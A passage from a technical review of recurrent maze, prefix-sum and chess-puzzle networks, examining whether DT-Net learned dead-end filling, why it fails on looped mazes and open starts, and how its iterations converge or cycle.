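The negative paint is dead-end filling. In the example above, it would cover the side branch in the same six rounds and pause at the same junction. The positive paint has no counterpart in plain dead-end filling, which never fills the start or the goal and treats every open cell as part of the route until the cell turns out to lead nowhere. The positive paint marks the route directly, spreading inwards from both ends.

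This makes the example take eight rounds instead of six, counting the first dabs of paint as round 1. After six rounds the side branch is entirely negative and six cells at each end of the route are positive, but three cells in the middle still have no paint. Since positive paint spreads from the two ends of the route, the procedure always needs at least half as many rounds as the route has cells, however short the side branches are. The two rules could also give different answers if the start were partway along a corridor, because positive paint would then spread from it in both directions, including the wrong one. The training mazes contain no such case.

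The pictures are suggestive, but they come from a single maze and show only a small part of the state. They would look much the same if the network tracked something else that happened to change in this order. Comparing the network's steps with the algorithm's over many mazes would give stronger evidence. According to Knutson and colleagues, *Algorithm Design for Learned Algorithms* (Schwarzschild, McLeish and colleagues, 2023) gives some evidence that DT-Net and dead-end filling agree in this stricter sense.

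A network with a different architecture seems to have learned a similar method. Esteves and colleagues trained their network to give only the next move from the start, as a single direction instead of a mask. They plotted how far the state at each position was from its final value and found that the states in the dead ends settled first. In one maze, by iteration 90, the positions that had not yet settled formed exactly the route from the start to the goal. A flood from the goal would have settled the cells near the goal first, so this order is evidence against that method. In a larger maze, the network gave the right move before the whole route had emerged, because the answer depends only on the state around the start. A few plots can't support much more than what Esteves and colleagues claim, which is that the network "appears to learn a parallel algorithm" that begins at the dead ends.

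### The same wrong answers

The best evidence about DT-Net comes from its mistakes. Knutson and colleagues wrote an ordinary program for dead-end filling and ran both it and the trained network on 143,000 mazes of various sizes, all with the start at a dead end. They added loops to some of the mazes by opening each wall between neighbouring points of a tree maze with a set probability. Dead-end filling does not fill these loops.

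DT-Net and dead-end filling produced identical outputs on 98.8% of the mazes, both where dead-end filling found the route and where it left loops in the mask.

This agreement is strong evidence of dead-end filling on mazes with loops, though it is weak evidence on tree mazes. A maze of the smallest size has at least 49 open cells, which a solver could mark in more than 500 trillion ways, nearly all of them wrong. A network that used flooding would have returned one shortest route, and one that had memorised common wall patterns would not be expected to reproduce the mistakes of dead-end filling. The network's output differed from the algorithm's on the remaining 1.2% of mazes, about 1,700, and Knutson and colleagues conclude only that the network has "approximately learned a form" of dead-end filling.

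The loops also help to choose between the two versions of the rule. Paint that reaches a loop from outside stops at the first junction, because two of the corridors there belong to the loop and neither can receive paint before the other. The loop would therefore never be painted, yet DT-Net marks loops as part of the route. If DT-Net does use two paints, an unpainted corridor must count as route in the final mask, as it does by default in plain dead-end filling. The positive paint would then add confidence to the answer without changing it.

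Knutson and colleagues ran the same comparison on PI-Net, which other researchers had trained on the same 9 × 9 mazes. PI-Net has as many weights as DT-Net, but it is an implicit network: it uses a numerical solver to find a state that another application of the block would leave unchanged, and takes its answer from that state. Its masks matched those of dead-end filling far less often than DT-Net's did. Many looked like the output of dead-end filling with a few stretches of corridor missing, especially when the maze was large or had many loops. Because only identical masks count as a match, the low score doesn't rule out a rougher version of the same method, but the evidence for one is visual resemblance.

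It is less certain why training should lead to dead-end filling when the masks came from a flood. Knutson and colleagues suggest that these networks may learn the simplest algorithm that fits the training data. Dead-end filling is simple because it needs only one number per cell, and the cells left unfilled at the end already form the required mask. The flood that Earle and colleagues built needs separate numbers for two fronts, their ages and the path.

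Progressive loss may also favor dead-end filling over flooding. It scores the mask after a random number of iterations, and each round of dead-end filling improves the mask by removing some wrong cells, while a flood doesn't improve it until it reaches the goal. But progressive loss was only 1% of the training loss for mazes, and networks trained without it also solved most of the 59 × 59 mazes, so it is probably not the main reason the network learned dead-end filling.

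## Where the maze networks fail: loops, open starts and broader training data

DT-Net's match with dead-end filling comes from mazes that all start at a dead end, and its perfect scores come from mazes that differ from the training set only in size. To see how far these results extend, Knutson and colleagues varied three properties of the test mazes:

- size, from 9 × 9 to 99 × 99 cells;
- percolation, the probability p with which the generator opens each wall that still separates two neighbouring points of a finished tree maze;
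- the start, which in training always had exactly one open neighbour and now could have up to four.

Maze size alone did not make DT-Net fail. PI-Net was nearly perfect on mazes up to 59 × 59 but less accurate on larger ones, and running it for 3,000 iterations instead of 1,000 did not change this.

Each wall that percolation opens adds a loop. A maze with g points on a side has 2g(g − 1) possible links and the tree uses g² − 1 of them, which leaves (g − 1)² walls to open. The probability that a maze has no loop is therefore

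(1 − p)^((g − 1)²).

A 9 × 9 maze has five points on a side and 16 walls whose removal would create a loop. If each such wall is removed with probability p = 0.01, about 15% of 9 × 9 mazes contain a loop, compared with 86% of 29 × 29 mazes.

### Loops that dead-end filling cannot remove

The maze on the left is the earlier example with one more wall opened, in the fourth row. The copy on the right shows what remains after dead-end filling, with filled cells drawn as walls.

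```
S # . # . # G        S # # # # # G
. # . # . # .        . # # # # # .
. # . . . # .        . # . . . # .
. # . # . # .        . # . # . # .
. . . . . . .        . . . . . . .
```

The first two rounds fill the same four cells as before, but the rest of the side branch is now part of a ring of eight cells, each with two neighbours on the ring. No cell of the ring can fill until one of those neighbours has filled, so none ever fills. The procedure stops with 20 cells marked, although the shortest route has 15.

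A rule can remove the longer side of a loop only if it can establish which side is longer, and one open-or-filled number per cell cannot record that. *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models* (Hoover, Blayney and Whittington, 2026) describes a tiny model that learned to fill dead ends. The model solved every test maze in a collection where each maze has only one route, but none in a collection with loops. With an added layer of neurons whose values fall with distance from the goal, it solved 99.9% of the looped mazes.

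DT-Net leaves loops in its answer, just as dead-end filling does. Its accuracy drops rapidly as soon as p rises above zero, and PI-Net's accuracy curve is nearly identical. In the first version of their paper, Knutson and colleagues report that both networks fail on any maze with a loop. If so, their accuracy tracks the share of mazes without loops, which for 9 × 9 mazes is 85% at p = 0.01 and 52% at p = 0.04.

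More iterations do not help on these mazes. Knutson and colleagues ran DT-Net for 30 iterations and found that its outputs did not change after that. When Zhou and colleagues retested the released network on 32 ordinary 9 × 9 mazes, it solved all of them at every iteration from 25 to 120, so 30 iterations should be enough for small mazes. Extra rounds would not help dead-end filling either, because once a round leaves the maze unchanged, every later round will too.

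A loop with two equal sides allows two shortest routes, so scoring against only one of them could exaggerate the failure. *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) points out this ambiguity in a benchmark of looped mazes that gives one reference route per maze. The published version of the study by Knutson and colleagues, however, accepts any valid shortest path, and a mask that keeps both sides of a loop still counts as a failure.

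A better defence of the networks is that loops make the task ill-posed. They were trained to mark the unique path, and a maze with a loop may not have one. Knutson and colleagues note that a person might reinterpret the task as finding the shortest path, but nothing in the training data favours that reading over others. In a later version of their paper, they suggest that the failures may be due to goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues an unintended goal.

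This defence works for the maze above, but not for a maze whose only loop lies at the end of a side branch. Such a maze has only one route from start to goal that never visits a cell twice, so the task is as well defined as in training. Dead-end filling still leaves the loop and the whole corridor leading to it in the mask. If the networks fail on every maze with a loop, they also fail on these.

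### Starts with more than one exit

Dead-end filling would score 100% on tree mazes with open starts, meaning starts with more than one open neighbour. It never fills the start, and any wrong corridors leading away from it fill from their far ends like all the others. But when Knutson and colleagues let the start fall on any point of a 9 × 9 maze, DT-Net's accuracy dropped from 1.00 to 0.72 and PI-Net's from 1.00 to 0.94. The share of failures stayed fairly stable as the mazes grew, and more iterations again made no difference.

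These averages understate the problem because some of the randomly placed starts were still dead ends, with only one open neighbour. Accuracy was 1.0 for those starts and fell with each additional open neighbour. If a fifth of the starts were dead ends, for example, DT-Net would have solved only 65% of the rest.

The result is evidence against the claim that DT-Net learned dead-end filling. The 98.8% agreement covers only mazes with dead-end starts, and when Knutson and colleagues ask whether the networks learned an algorithm, they answer "Partially". PI-Net matches dead-end filling much less closely than DT-Net does on mazes with loops but more closely here, so agreement on one kind of unfamiliar maze is evidently a poor guide to agreement on another.

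The failure also helps to settle the disagreement over where the training mazes start. Every start was probably a dead end, although *Datasets for Studying Generalization from Easy to Hard Examples* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) also describes the starts as random. If they had been random, DT-Net would often have trained on open starts, and it could hardly have learned its training mazes almost perfectly while failing on so many mazes with open starts.

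If the start had only one open neighbour in each of DT-Net's training mazes, that neighbour was always on the route, and the network could rely on this without making errors on those mazes. The negative and positive paint interpretation in *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* suggests one way this could fail when the start has several open neighbours. Positive paint would also enter the wrong corridors and meet the negative paint coming from their dead ends. The mask would then contain extra cells running outwards from the start.

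Alternatively, the network may keep the start from filling only when it has walls on three sides, as it did in training. If so, an open start would fill once its wrong corridors had filled. The next cell on the route would then become a dead end, and filling would continue along the route towards the goal, leaving parts of the route missing.

The known errors do not fit either account neatly. Knutson and colleagues found no clear pattern. Some masks were wrong by one or two pixels, and others lacked large pieces of the route. In their examples, the mistakes are often in or right beside the start cell. The missing pieces favour the second account, but a few examples are not enough to decide between the two, and the networks may fail on different mazes for different reasons.

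A count of missing and extra cells would help. In *The Confidence Shortcut*, Kim and No (2026) made one for a different kind of model, also trained on tree mazes, which labels cells one at a time in order of confidence. With standard training, 73% of the failures they analysed added a branch off the route. In two versions whose training emphasised confident predictions, 97% and 100% of the failures removed part of the route. Kim and No attribute the errors to the model judging each cell from a short stretch of maze around it, a shortcut that can fail inside a long corridor. When they made the standard model label cells in the order of dead-end filling, without retraining it, its accuracy on routes with corridors of at least 60 cells rose from 93% to 100%.

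Reading out DT-Net's mask after every iteration would show whether a missing piece grows from the start, as it should if the start loses its protection. Another test would be to swap the colours of the start and the goal. The correct mask stays the same, but if the goal is at a dead end, the swap turns an open-start maze into one with a dead-end start. If DT-Net solved the swapped maze, that would show that it can find the route and that the fault lies in how it treats an open cell of the start's colour.

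### Training on mazes with loops

Knutson and colleagues then trained new DT-Net, IT-Net and FF-Net networks on 9 × 9 mazes with percolation values of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99. They built IT-Net, an implicit network, because the training code for PI-Net was hard to adapt. FF-Net is a feed-forward network with 30 layers and roughly ten times as many weights as IT-Net, and it cannot be run for longer. They tested each network on 1,000 mazes at every combination of size and percolation.

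A training percolation of 0.01 was enough to raise overall accuracy sharply, especially for DT-Net. Some improvement was expected because most of the test mazes had loops, but the share of looped training mazes needed was surprisingly small. By the formula above, about 15% of the 90,000 training mazes had a loop at this setting, which is still more than 13,000 mazes.

Knutson (2025), in *Generalizing with neural networks on mazes*, interprets the jump as a switch in the algorithm that the network emulates. The later paper calls it only a "possible indication" of one. The DT-Net trained without loops perfectly solved loop-free mazes larger than those in training, but networks became less able to solve larger mazes as training percolation increased. The networks trained with loops did better overall, but their accuracy fell as the test mazes differed more from the training mazes. Knutson and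 colleagues could not match these networks' answers to any algorithm.

Part of this loss may come from the test, because larger mazes have more loops at the same percolation. At a percolation of 0.1, a 9 × 9 maze has 1.6 extra openings on average and a 29 × 29 maze has almost 20, and mishandling a single loop makes the whole answer wrong.

The rest of the loss could have at least two causes. The network may have learned to compare distances, which requires it to represent larger numbers in larger mazes than it did in training, whereas dead-end filling needs the same single number per cell at any size. Alternatively, it may have kept dead-end filling and added corrections for the short loops common in small mazes, and these corrections would fail on longer loops. Varying loop length separately from maze size would help distinguish these explanations.

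The kind of error a network makes would also help show how it solves mazes. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) examines the mistakes of a transformer trained on looped mazes. Of 33 wrong answers, 31 were complete paths to the goal that were longer than necessary, 22 of them by only two steps. Errors like these come from choosing a slightly worse route, while leftover loops in the mask would suggest that a network was still filling dead ends.

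Each result for the retrained networks also comes from a single network, selected for good performance after a search over training settings. Networks of this type vary considerably between training runs, so the exact size of the jump at 0.01 is uncertain. The direction of the change is more certain, because DT-Net and IT-Net both improved despite their different designs and training methods.

### Does training pick the simplest rule?

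Knutson and colleagues tentatively suggest that these networks learn the simplest algorithm that fits the training data. If so, that would explain why the networks fail on mazes with loops, because dead-end filling is enough to solve the tree mazes used in training.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) supports the general idea but doesn't test it on these networks. It argues that a preference for short rules helps when the test data resemble the training data, but that outside the training domain the shortest rule that fits may be a shortcut. One of its examples is recognising strings made of some number of zeros followed by the same number of ones. If training covers only strings of up to four symbols, a rule that accepts just 01 and 0011 makes no mistakes there, but it rejects every longer correct string.

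*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) makes the preference more precise by treating learning as compression. The best rule is the one with the smallest total of

length of the rule + length of the data given the rule.

The second term grows with the rule's mistakes, so the preferred rule can change as the training data grow. For mazes, this predicts a switch from dead-end filling to a rule that handles loops. Suppose the loop rule takes D more bits to describe, and dead-end filling needs e bits of corrections for each looped maze. Dead-end filling then gives the shorter total description until the number of looped mazes exceeds D/e. The jump in accuracy at a training percolation of 0.01 is consistent with a threshold below about 13,000 mazes. But a clean switch to a general rule for loops should also have let the networks solve larger mazes, and they did not.

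IT-Net is harder to reconcile with the suggestion that training finds the simplest rule that fits the data. When Knutson and colleagues trained it only on tree mazes, it solved mazes with loops better than the other networks trained that way. In one example it returned a shortest path, and in another a single valid path that was longer than necessary. DT-Net, trained on the same kind of maze, keeps the loops. If training always found the simplest rule, both networks should have learned the same one, unless which rule is simplest depends on the architecture and training method.

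Open starts create a similar difficulty for the simplicity account. Dead-end filling fits the training mazes and also handles open starts, but the rule that DT-Net learned fails on them. If the account is right, DT-Net's rule must be simpler than dead-end filling by some measure, and nobody has said which. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) finds the same gap in explanations of neural networks generally. Classical learning theory includes proofs that link generalization to the simplicity of a whole class of models, but no such proof exists for the simplicity of an individual model. Without a measure fixed in advance, one could describe almost any learned rule as the simplest.

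## Whether the iteration settles: fixed points, cycles and recovery from disturbance

A maze-solving algorithm should keep its answer once it has found it, however long it runs. Ideally the answer should also depend only on the maze, not on the initial contents of working memory. Dead-end filling has the first property but not the second, because it never reopens a filled cell. If a run on a tree maze begins with one cell in the middle of the route already filled, the filling spreads in both directions until only the start and the goal remain open. Testing a trained network for these two properties can therefore provide information about its rule that is not available from finished masks.

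### Contraction and path independence

Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, illustrate the second property with two one-line systems. The first replaces x with x + 1. After ten steps it has gone from 0 to 10, or from 5 to 15, so the result depends on both the starting value and the number of steps. The second replaces x with (x + 1)/2. Since

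(x + 1)/2 − 1 = (x − 1)/2,

each step halves the distance to 1. Starting from 9, the values are 5, 3, 2 and 1.5. Starting from −7, they are −3, −1, 0 and 0.5. Both runs approach 1.

The second system is a contraction, which means that each application brings any two states closer together by at least a fixed factor K below 1:

‖T(u, d) − T(v, d)‖ ≤ K ‖u − v‖.

Here T is the repeated block, d is the problem and ‖u − v‖ is the distance between two states. For (x + 1)/2, K is one half. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, repeating a contraction converges from any starting state to the same fixed point, a state that another iteration does not change. After k iterations, the distance between two runs on the same problem is at most Kᵏ times their initial distance.

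Path independence is a weaker condition, requiring only that the iteration reach the same long-run behaviour from every starting state, whether that is a fixed point or a cycle. A useful path-independent network needs recall, because without it the network would end up the same way for every problem.

Anil and colleagues hypothesise that, among networks that fit the training data, path-independent ones gain more from extra iterations. They note that gradient descent on a bowl-shaped function gets closer to the minimum with more steps, wherever it begins. A weather simulation, by contrast, depends on its starting conditions, and running it for longer does not improve the forecast for a given day.

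### Measuring and changing path independence

To measure path independence, Anil and colleagues defined the Asymptotic Alignment score. For two problems, A and B, it works as follows:

1. Run the network on each problem from the usual starting state, often all zeros, and save the two final states.
2. Run it on A again, starting from B's final state, and on B again, starting from A's.
3. For each problem, compute the cosine similarity of the two final states, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.
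4. Average the two similarities.

In practice the batches of problems were larger. A score near 1 means that state left over from another problem has almost no effect on the final state. The score can be near 1 even without an exact fixed point, because a cycle that is small compared with the state barely changes the state's direction.

Comparing two final states tests only a few of the possible starts, so they also used an optimizer to search for starting states that would lead the network to wrong answers. On 13 × 13 mazes, a network with a score of 0.32 solved 87% from the usual start but none from the starts the optimizer found. A network with a score of 1.00 solved every maze from both kinds of start. Results on 64-bit prefix sums were similar.

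Exchanging final states also distinguishes between two rules for prefix sums that finish in the same order, the sweep and the running total. After an exchange, a sweep overwrites the other string's wrong values from left to right, whereas a running total would stay wrong. Networks that give correct answers with a score near 1 are therefore unlikely to be keeping running totals. This evidence comes from networks similar, but not identical, to those of Bansal and colleagues.

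Across many training configurations, path independence and accuracy rose together, provided the networks ran for long enough. To test whether one caused the other, Anil and colleagues retrained twelve prefix-sum networks in three ways:

- starting half of each batch from random noise instead of zeros;
- varying the number of iterations at random;
- adding a penalty when runs on the same string from different random starts ended in similar states.

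The first two changes raised both the score and the accuracy, and the penalty lowered both. With mixed starts, some five-layer networks did poorly at their training depth but reached perfect accuracy when run for many more iterations.

These experiments are better evidence than the correlation, but they don't isolate path independence as the cause. Varying the number of iterations also directly trains the network to give correct answers at different stopping points. The penalty forces final states apart, so some of them may no longer encode the correct answer.

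### Disturbing a run partway through

Bansal and colleagues disturbed runs already under way. On 13 × 13 mazes, they added random noise to the state after the first iteration, replaced the state with zeros, or ran the network for 50 iterations and then swapped in the state from a different maze. The table shows the average number of iterations to a solution, with the best accuracy in brackets.

| Network | Undisturbed | Noise | Zeros | State from another maze |
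|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither remedy | 27.7 (87%) | – (0%) | – (0%) | – (0%) |
| Progressive loss only | 16.9 (95%) | – (0%) | – (0%) | – (0%) |
| Recall only | 23.5 (100%) | 35.7 (100%) | 35.0 (96%) | 33.9 (97%) |
| Recall and progressive loss | 22.1 (100%) | 25.1 (100%) | 22.5 (100%) | 28.8 (100%) |

According to the appendix, the runs in the "Zeros" column lost their state at the first iteration. Networks with recall also recovered when Bansal and colleagues erased the state after 50 iterations, by which point the networks had already solved the maze.

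Two of the three failures without recall were inevitable. A network that receives the maze only once cannot return to it after a swap, so it solves the other maze. It also cannot recover from a state of all zeros because, as Bear and colleagues note, these networks have no bias terms (constants added to a layer's output), so the state stays at zero.

Recall makes recovery possible but doesn't guarantee it, so the successful recoveries are more informative. Progressive loss also made recovery faster. Noise delayed networks with both recall and progressive loss by only three iterations, compared with twelve for networks with recall alone.

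In another test, Bansal and colleagues moved the goal two steps closer to the start after 50 iterations. Networks with recall corrected the route within a few iterations. Plain dead-end filling would also pass this test, because the old goal would become an ordinary dead end and the algorithm would fill the two extra cells in two rounds. The prefix-sum networks with recall also corrected their answers after one bit of a solved string was changed.

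However, plain dead-end filling would fail when one maze is swapped for another, because cells off the old route would stay filled even where the new route runs through them. The networks must therefore be able to reopen filled cells, even if their finished masks match those of dead-end filling.

On a tree maze, a local rule can reach the same mask as dead-end filling from any starting state if each cell stores a flag for each neighbour. The flag records whether the path through that neighbour leads to the start or the goal. At each iteration, the cell turns the flag on if the neighbour is the start or the goal, or if the neighbour has a flag on for any direction other than back to the cell. Otherwise, it turns the flag off. A cell belongs to the route if it is the start or the goal, or has at least two flags on. A dead end has no other direction to check, so the flag pointing to it is correct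 after one iteration, whatever its earlier value, and correct flags then spread inwards. DT-Net has 128 numbers per pixel, which is enough to store such flags, but whether it uses anything like them is unknown.

Some definitions of optimization treat this kind of recovery as its mark, but the flag rule recovers without comparing any routes.

### Long runs that end in a cycle

Bansal and colleagues also measured how far the state moved at each iteration. In networks with recall, the changes shrank, even when the input was random noise instead of a maze, while in maze networks without recall, they exploded. Bansal and colleagues concluded that their networks converge to fixed points, but in much longer runs, DT-Net's changes usually level off above zero.

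Knutson and colleagues ran DT-Net and PI-Net, the implicit network of Anil and colleagues, on 100 tree mazes of each size, all with the start at a dead end. They examined the states from iteration 3,001 to 3,400 and classified the patterns automatically using Betti numbers, which come from topology. If a ball is drawn around each of the 400 states, the first Betti number is the number of separate clumps the balls form, and the second is the number of loops that enclose a hole. They counted only features that persist over a wide range of ball sizes. A fixed point gives one clump and no hole, alternation between two states gives two clumps and no hole, and jumping back and forth between two loops gives two clumps and two holes.

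PI-Net reached a fixed point on every maze. DT-Net was tested on 600 mazes ranging from 9 × 9 to 59 × 59 and reached a fixed point on only 15, all of which were 9 × 9. It alternated between two states on 558 mazes (93%). On most of the others, it moved around one loop or between two loops.

DT-Net ends up alternating between two states, and the distance between them never shrinks, so its block is not a contraction. It still solved every maze in the standard size test. PI-Net reaches fixed points but made mistakes on mazes larger than 59 × 59. Knutson and colleagues found no correlation between the type of long-run behaviour and accuracy.

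A state that keeps changing can still give a constant answer because the readout discards most of the state. For example, suppose a state consists of two numbers, x and a nonzero s, and each iteration replaces x with (x + 1)/2 and s with −s. The state never settles, but x approaches 1, so a readout that uses only x does settle. Training scores only the answer, so it doesn't penalize changes that the readout ignores. A program that waits for the state to stop changing would never stop on such a run.

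The fixed points that PI-Net reaches also depend on the numerical solver used to find them. Knutson and colleagues found that PI-Net failed on every 49 × 49 maze with what appears to be the solver's original memory limit of 40 stored states. They raised the limit to 1,000 for their tests, but some of the remaining errors may still come from the solver rather than the learned rule.

On mazes unlike those in training, the answer can keep changing. Inui, Konishi and Kawahara (2026), in *Invariant-Measure Reasoners*, ran the released DT-Net for 5,000 iterations on tree mazes from 9 × 9 to 99 × 99. The network solved every maze that started at a dead end. For open starts, they checked whether the answer changed between iterations 4,900 and 5,000. They also retrained the readout on ordinary 9 × 9 mazes, without changing the block, and tried averaging its outputs over the run instead of using only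 the latest.

| Open neighbours at the start | Readout | Steady and correct | Steady and wrong | Still changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Original | 76.6% | 17.3% | 6.1% |
| 2 | Retrained | 81.5% | 13.9% | 4.5% |
| 2 | Retrained and averaged | 84.5% | 15.1% | 0.4% |
| 3 | Original | 25.3% | 57.9% | 16.8% |
| 3 | Retrained | 26.3% | 62.8% | 10.9% |
| 3 | Retrained and averaged | 28.4% | 70.2% | 1.4% |

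Cycles are therefore harmless on mazes like those in training, but not on all mazes. Averaging nearly stops the answers from changing, but for starts with three open neighbours it mostly turns unsteady answers into steady wrong ones. Most failures on open starts were already steady before averaging, so they come from the rule itself rather than a failure to settle.

### Freezing pixels as their answers arrive

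A network could hold a solved maze by having each pixel store its answer and stop taking part in the computation, or by having the pixels keep rebuilding the answer together. Zhou and colleagues tested these possibilities in October 2026 by freezing parts of the state.

They first used their looped transformers, in which the answer at position k appears at iteration k. They froze each position's state from that iteration on while later positions continued to update. In networks that normally retained their answers almost perfectly, accuracy on the last position fell from 100% to 4%. Freezing each position two iterations later restored accuracy to 99.8%. When they instead saved each answer outside the network as it appeared and left the states alone, every saved answer was correct. The early states therefore contained the right answers but were not yet fit for later positions to use.

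The released DT-Net checkpoint, which kept its solutions to the 9 × 9 mazes when left alone, behaved similarly. Zhou and colleagues defined the arrival of a pixel's answer as the last iteration at which that answer changed in an undisturbed run, which was iteration 6.2 on average. They then repeated the runs, freezing each pixel's state at its arrival or a few iterations later:

| Treatment | 9 × 9 mazes solved, of 32 | 33 × 33 mazes solved, of 32 |
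|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 32 | 19 |
| Answers saved outside the network | 32 | 19 |
| Frozen at arrival | 0 | 0 |
| Frozen 1 iteration later | 3 | 0 |
| Frozen 2 iterations later | 28 | 2 |
| Frozen 4 iterations later | 32 | 18 |

Plain dead-end filling would pass this test without any delay, because the one number in each cell is the answer. DT-Net's pixels must hold more than that, and the extra information takes a few more iterations to reach a usable form. After that, the stored state is enough to preserve a solution, so the network does not need to keep rebuilding every pixel. It can evidently rebuild a solution from the maze when its state is erased.

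Freezing is also a harsher disturbance than noise or a swap, because a network can correct a wrong state only by updating it, and freezing permanently prevents the update.

Zhou and colleagues point out several limits. They tested one checkpoint on 32 mazes of each size, and accuracy on 33 × 33 mazes was still rising when the runs ended at iteration 120. DT-Net's readout also combines the states of neighbouring pixels, so a frozen pixel's answer can still change. This happened to 2.9% of pixels frozen at arrival, and a single wrong pixel is enough to fail a maze. The experiments don't show what the extra iterations accomplish. In the transformers, the changing states may also carry information about timing or order, which freezing would also block.

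### Forcing the block to contract

Some developers of looped models in 2026 train for fixed points, but a network can also have convergence built into its architecture. Bear and colleagues did this with a Lipschitz constraint, which limits how much a function can magnify the difference between two inputs. If one layer multiplies differences by at most K₁ and the next by at most K₂, the two together multiply them by at most K₁K₂. Keeping every factor below 1 makes the whole block a contraction. Recall preserves this property because it adds the same quantity to both states, which cancels in their difference.

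The skip connections in the older design do interfere. They add a group of layers B to its own input, giving u + B(u), which can magnify differences by as much as 1 + K_B. Bear and colleagues replaced this sum with a weighted average,

(1 − γ)u + γB(u),

whose factor is at most (1 − γ) + γK_B. This is below 1 whenever K_B is below 1 and γ is above 0. Training chooses γ separately for each of the numbers in a cell's state.

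Too strong a contraction would prevent distant parts of a problem from influencing each other. In a 512-bit string, the first bit needs at least 102 iterations to affect the last output. If the contraction constant K were 0.9, the bit's contribution from one iteration would shrink to at most 0.9¹⁰², or about 0.002%, of its original size before reaching that output. With K at 0.99, up to 36% could remain. Bear and colleagues therefore kept K just below 1.

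The guarantee depends on the estimate of each layer's factor, and Bear and colleagues call their constant approximate. When they analysed the older networks, they calculated the factor from a filter's weights arranged as a single matrix, which can underestimate it for a convolution. A filter with three weights of 1/√3 has a factor of 1 by this calculation, but it multiplies a long constant string by √3, or about 1.7, because the contributions from neighbouring positions add up. If the constraint uses the same calculation, it makes convergence likely but does not guarantee it.

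Convergence does not guarantee a correct answer. When Bear and colleagues trained their constrained design on 9 × 9 mazes, the usual training size, it often learned trivial solutions that failed on larger mazes. They instead trained it on 17 × 17 mazes and tested it on 33 × 33 mazes.

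## Chess puzzles: gains from iteration with no recovered algorithm

Schwarzschild and colleagues trained recurrent networks on a third task, chess puzzles. Prefix sums and mazes get harder as they get larger, whereas chess puzzles vary widely in difficulty on the same 64 squares. Extra iterations helped much less on chess than on the other two tasks, and nobody has worked out what rule the networks learned for it.

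### The puzzles

The puzzles come from Lichess, an open-source chess server. Lichess ran the chess engine Stockfish over 200 million user games and picked out positions with a unique best sequence of moves, such as a forced checkmate. The input to the network is an 8 × 8 grid with twelve numbers per square, one for each type and colour of piece. The network scores every square, and the two highest-scoring squares must be the ones where the correct move starts and ends. The network only has to find the first move, even when the solution is several moves long.

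Lichess also gives each puzzle a difficulty rating. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained on the 600,000 easiest puzzles, all rated below 1,385, and tested on 100,000 harder ones.

No two squares on a chessboard are more than seven steps apart, and the network has applied eight layers after one iteration, so every output can already depend on the whole board. Any benefit from extra iterations on a chess puzzle must therefore come from further processing of the same information.

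### What the repeated block added

The 2021 networks used 20 to 24 iterations. On unseen puzzles of the training difficulty, recurrent networks scored 92% and feed-forward networks 84%. Recurrent networks also did better on harder puzzles and improved a little more when run for longer, but Schwarzschild and colleagues called these gains "modest" compared with those on the other two tasks.

A year later, Bansal and colleagues trained and compared wider networks with up to 30 iterations, adding recall and progressive loss. The table gives accuracy on unseen puzzles as difficult as the training puzzles, and peak accuracy on the next 100,000 puzzles in order of rating.

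| Network | Training difficulty | Next 100,000 | Iteration of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward, equal depth | 83.2% | 61.2% | – |
| Recurrent, neither remedy | 92.9% | 78.8% | 32 |
| Progressive loss only | 94.2% | 82.3% | 43 |
| Recall only | 94.2% | 82.1% | 29 |
| Recall and progressive loss | 94.2% | 82.7% | 57 |

The two remedies together add about four points on the harder puzzles, and either one alone provides most of that gain. Using both matters more in long runs. The accuracy of every recurrent network that lacked one or both fell substantially after about 70 iterations, even with recall, which had been enough to prevent overthinking on mazes.

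Weight tying made a larger difference than either remedy. But most of its advantage was present at the training depth, and two of the four recurrent versions peaked within two iterations of that depth, whereas on large mazes the peak came long after it. The chess results may therefore reflect differences in memorisation more than extended computation. The feed-forward network has about thirty times as many weights in its middle layers, so it can fit its training puzzles in more ways that do not generalise to new ones.

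The comparison is also somewhat uneven. Bansal and colleagues required networks to reach 99% training accuracy to be included in their averages, and about half of the chess networks did not. But the feed-forward networks in their results average 96.9% on the training puzzles, so not all of them can have met that requirement.

Even the best recurrent networks did not learn a method that works throughout the training range. With both remedies, they solved 99.3% of the puzzles they had trained on but only 94.2% of unseen puzzles of the same difficulty. On 9 × 9 mazes, the same design solved 99.7% of unseen examples. A correct procedure for finding the best move would work equally well on seen and unseen puzzles, so the chess networks must rely partly on memory or on patterns that sometimes give the wrong move.

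### A ceiling on harder puzzles

Bansal and colleagues also tested puzzles ranked from 700,000 to 800,000 and from 1,000,000 to 1,100,000. Recall and progressive loss still helped a great deal, but accuracy seemed to reach a limit that more iterations did not raise.

Bear and colleagues' constrained design hit about the same accuracy ceiling as the older design on the hardest of these puzzles. Their constraint limits growth in the network's state, so unstable growth probably doesn't explain the ceiling. They note that their networks never reached 100% accuracy in training and so were unlikely to solve every harder puzzle. But imperfect training accuracy can explain only a small part of the shortfall in the earlier networks, which came within a percentage point of 100% in training.

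A network can play strong chess without a repeated block. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) describes a feed-forward transformer with 270 million weights that chose each move directly from the board, without a search program, and reached a rating of 2895 in fast games on Lichess. The ceiling therefore comes from these particular networks and their training, and is not a general limit on networks that play without external search.

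### What the ratings measure

*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) explains that Lichess treats each attempt at a puzzle as a game between the user and the puzzle, and a failed attempt counts as a win for the puzzle. A puzzle's rating therefore measures how hard people find it, which may not match how much computation it requires.

A program that works through future positions has to look further ahead to solve a puzzle whose answer is five obvious checks in a row than one whose answer is a quiet move that makes checkmate unavoidable on the next turn. But the quiet move may defeat more people, giving that puzzle the higher rating. *Predicting Chess Puzzle Difficulty with Transformers* (2024) likewise attributes difficulty largely to human perception, because players have to recognise patterns and tactical motifs among many possible moves.

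The networks' task also differs from the one people face, because a network has to give only the first move of the solution, while a user has to play all of it. In the five-check puzzle, the first check may be easy to guess. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may be "weak surrogates for algorithmic complexity".

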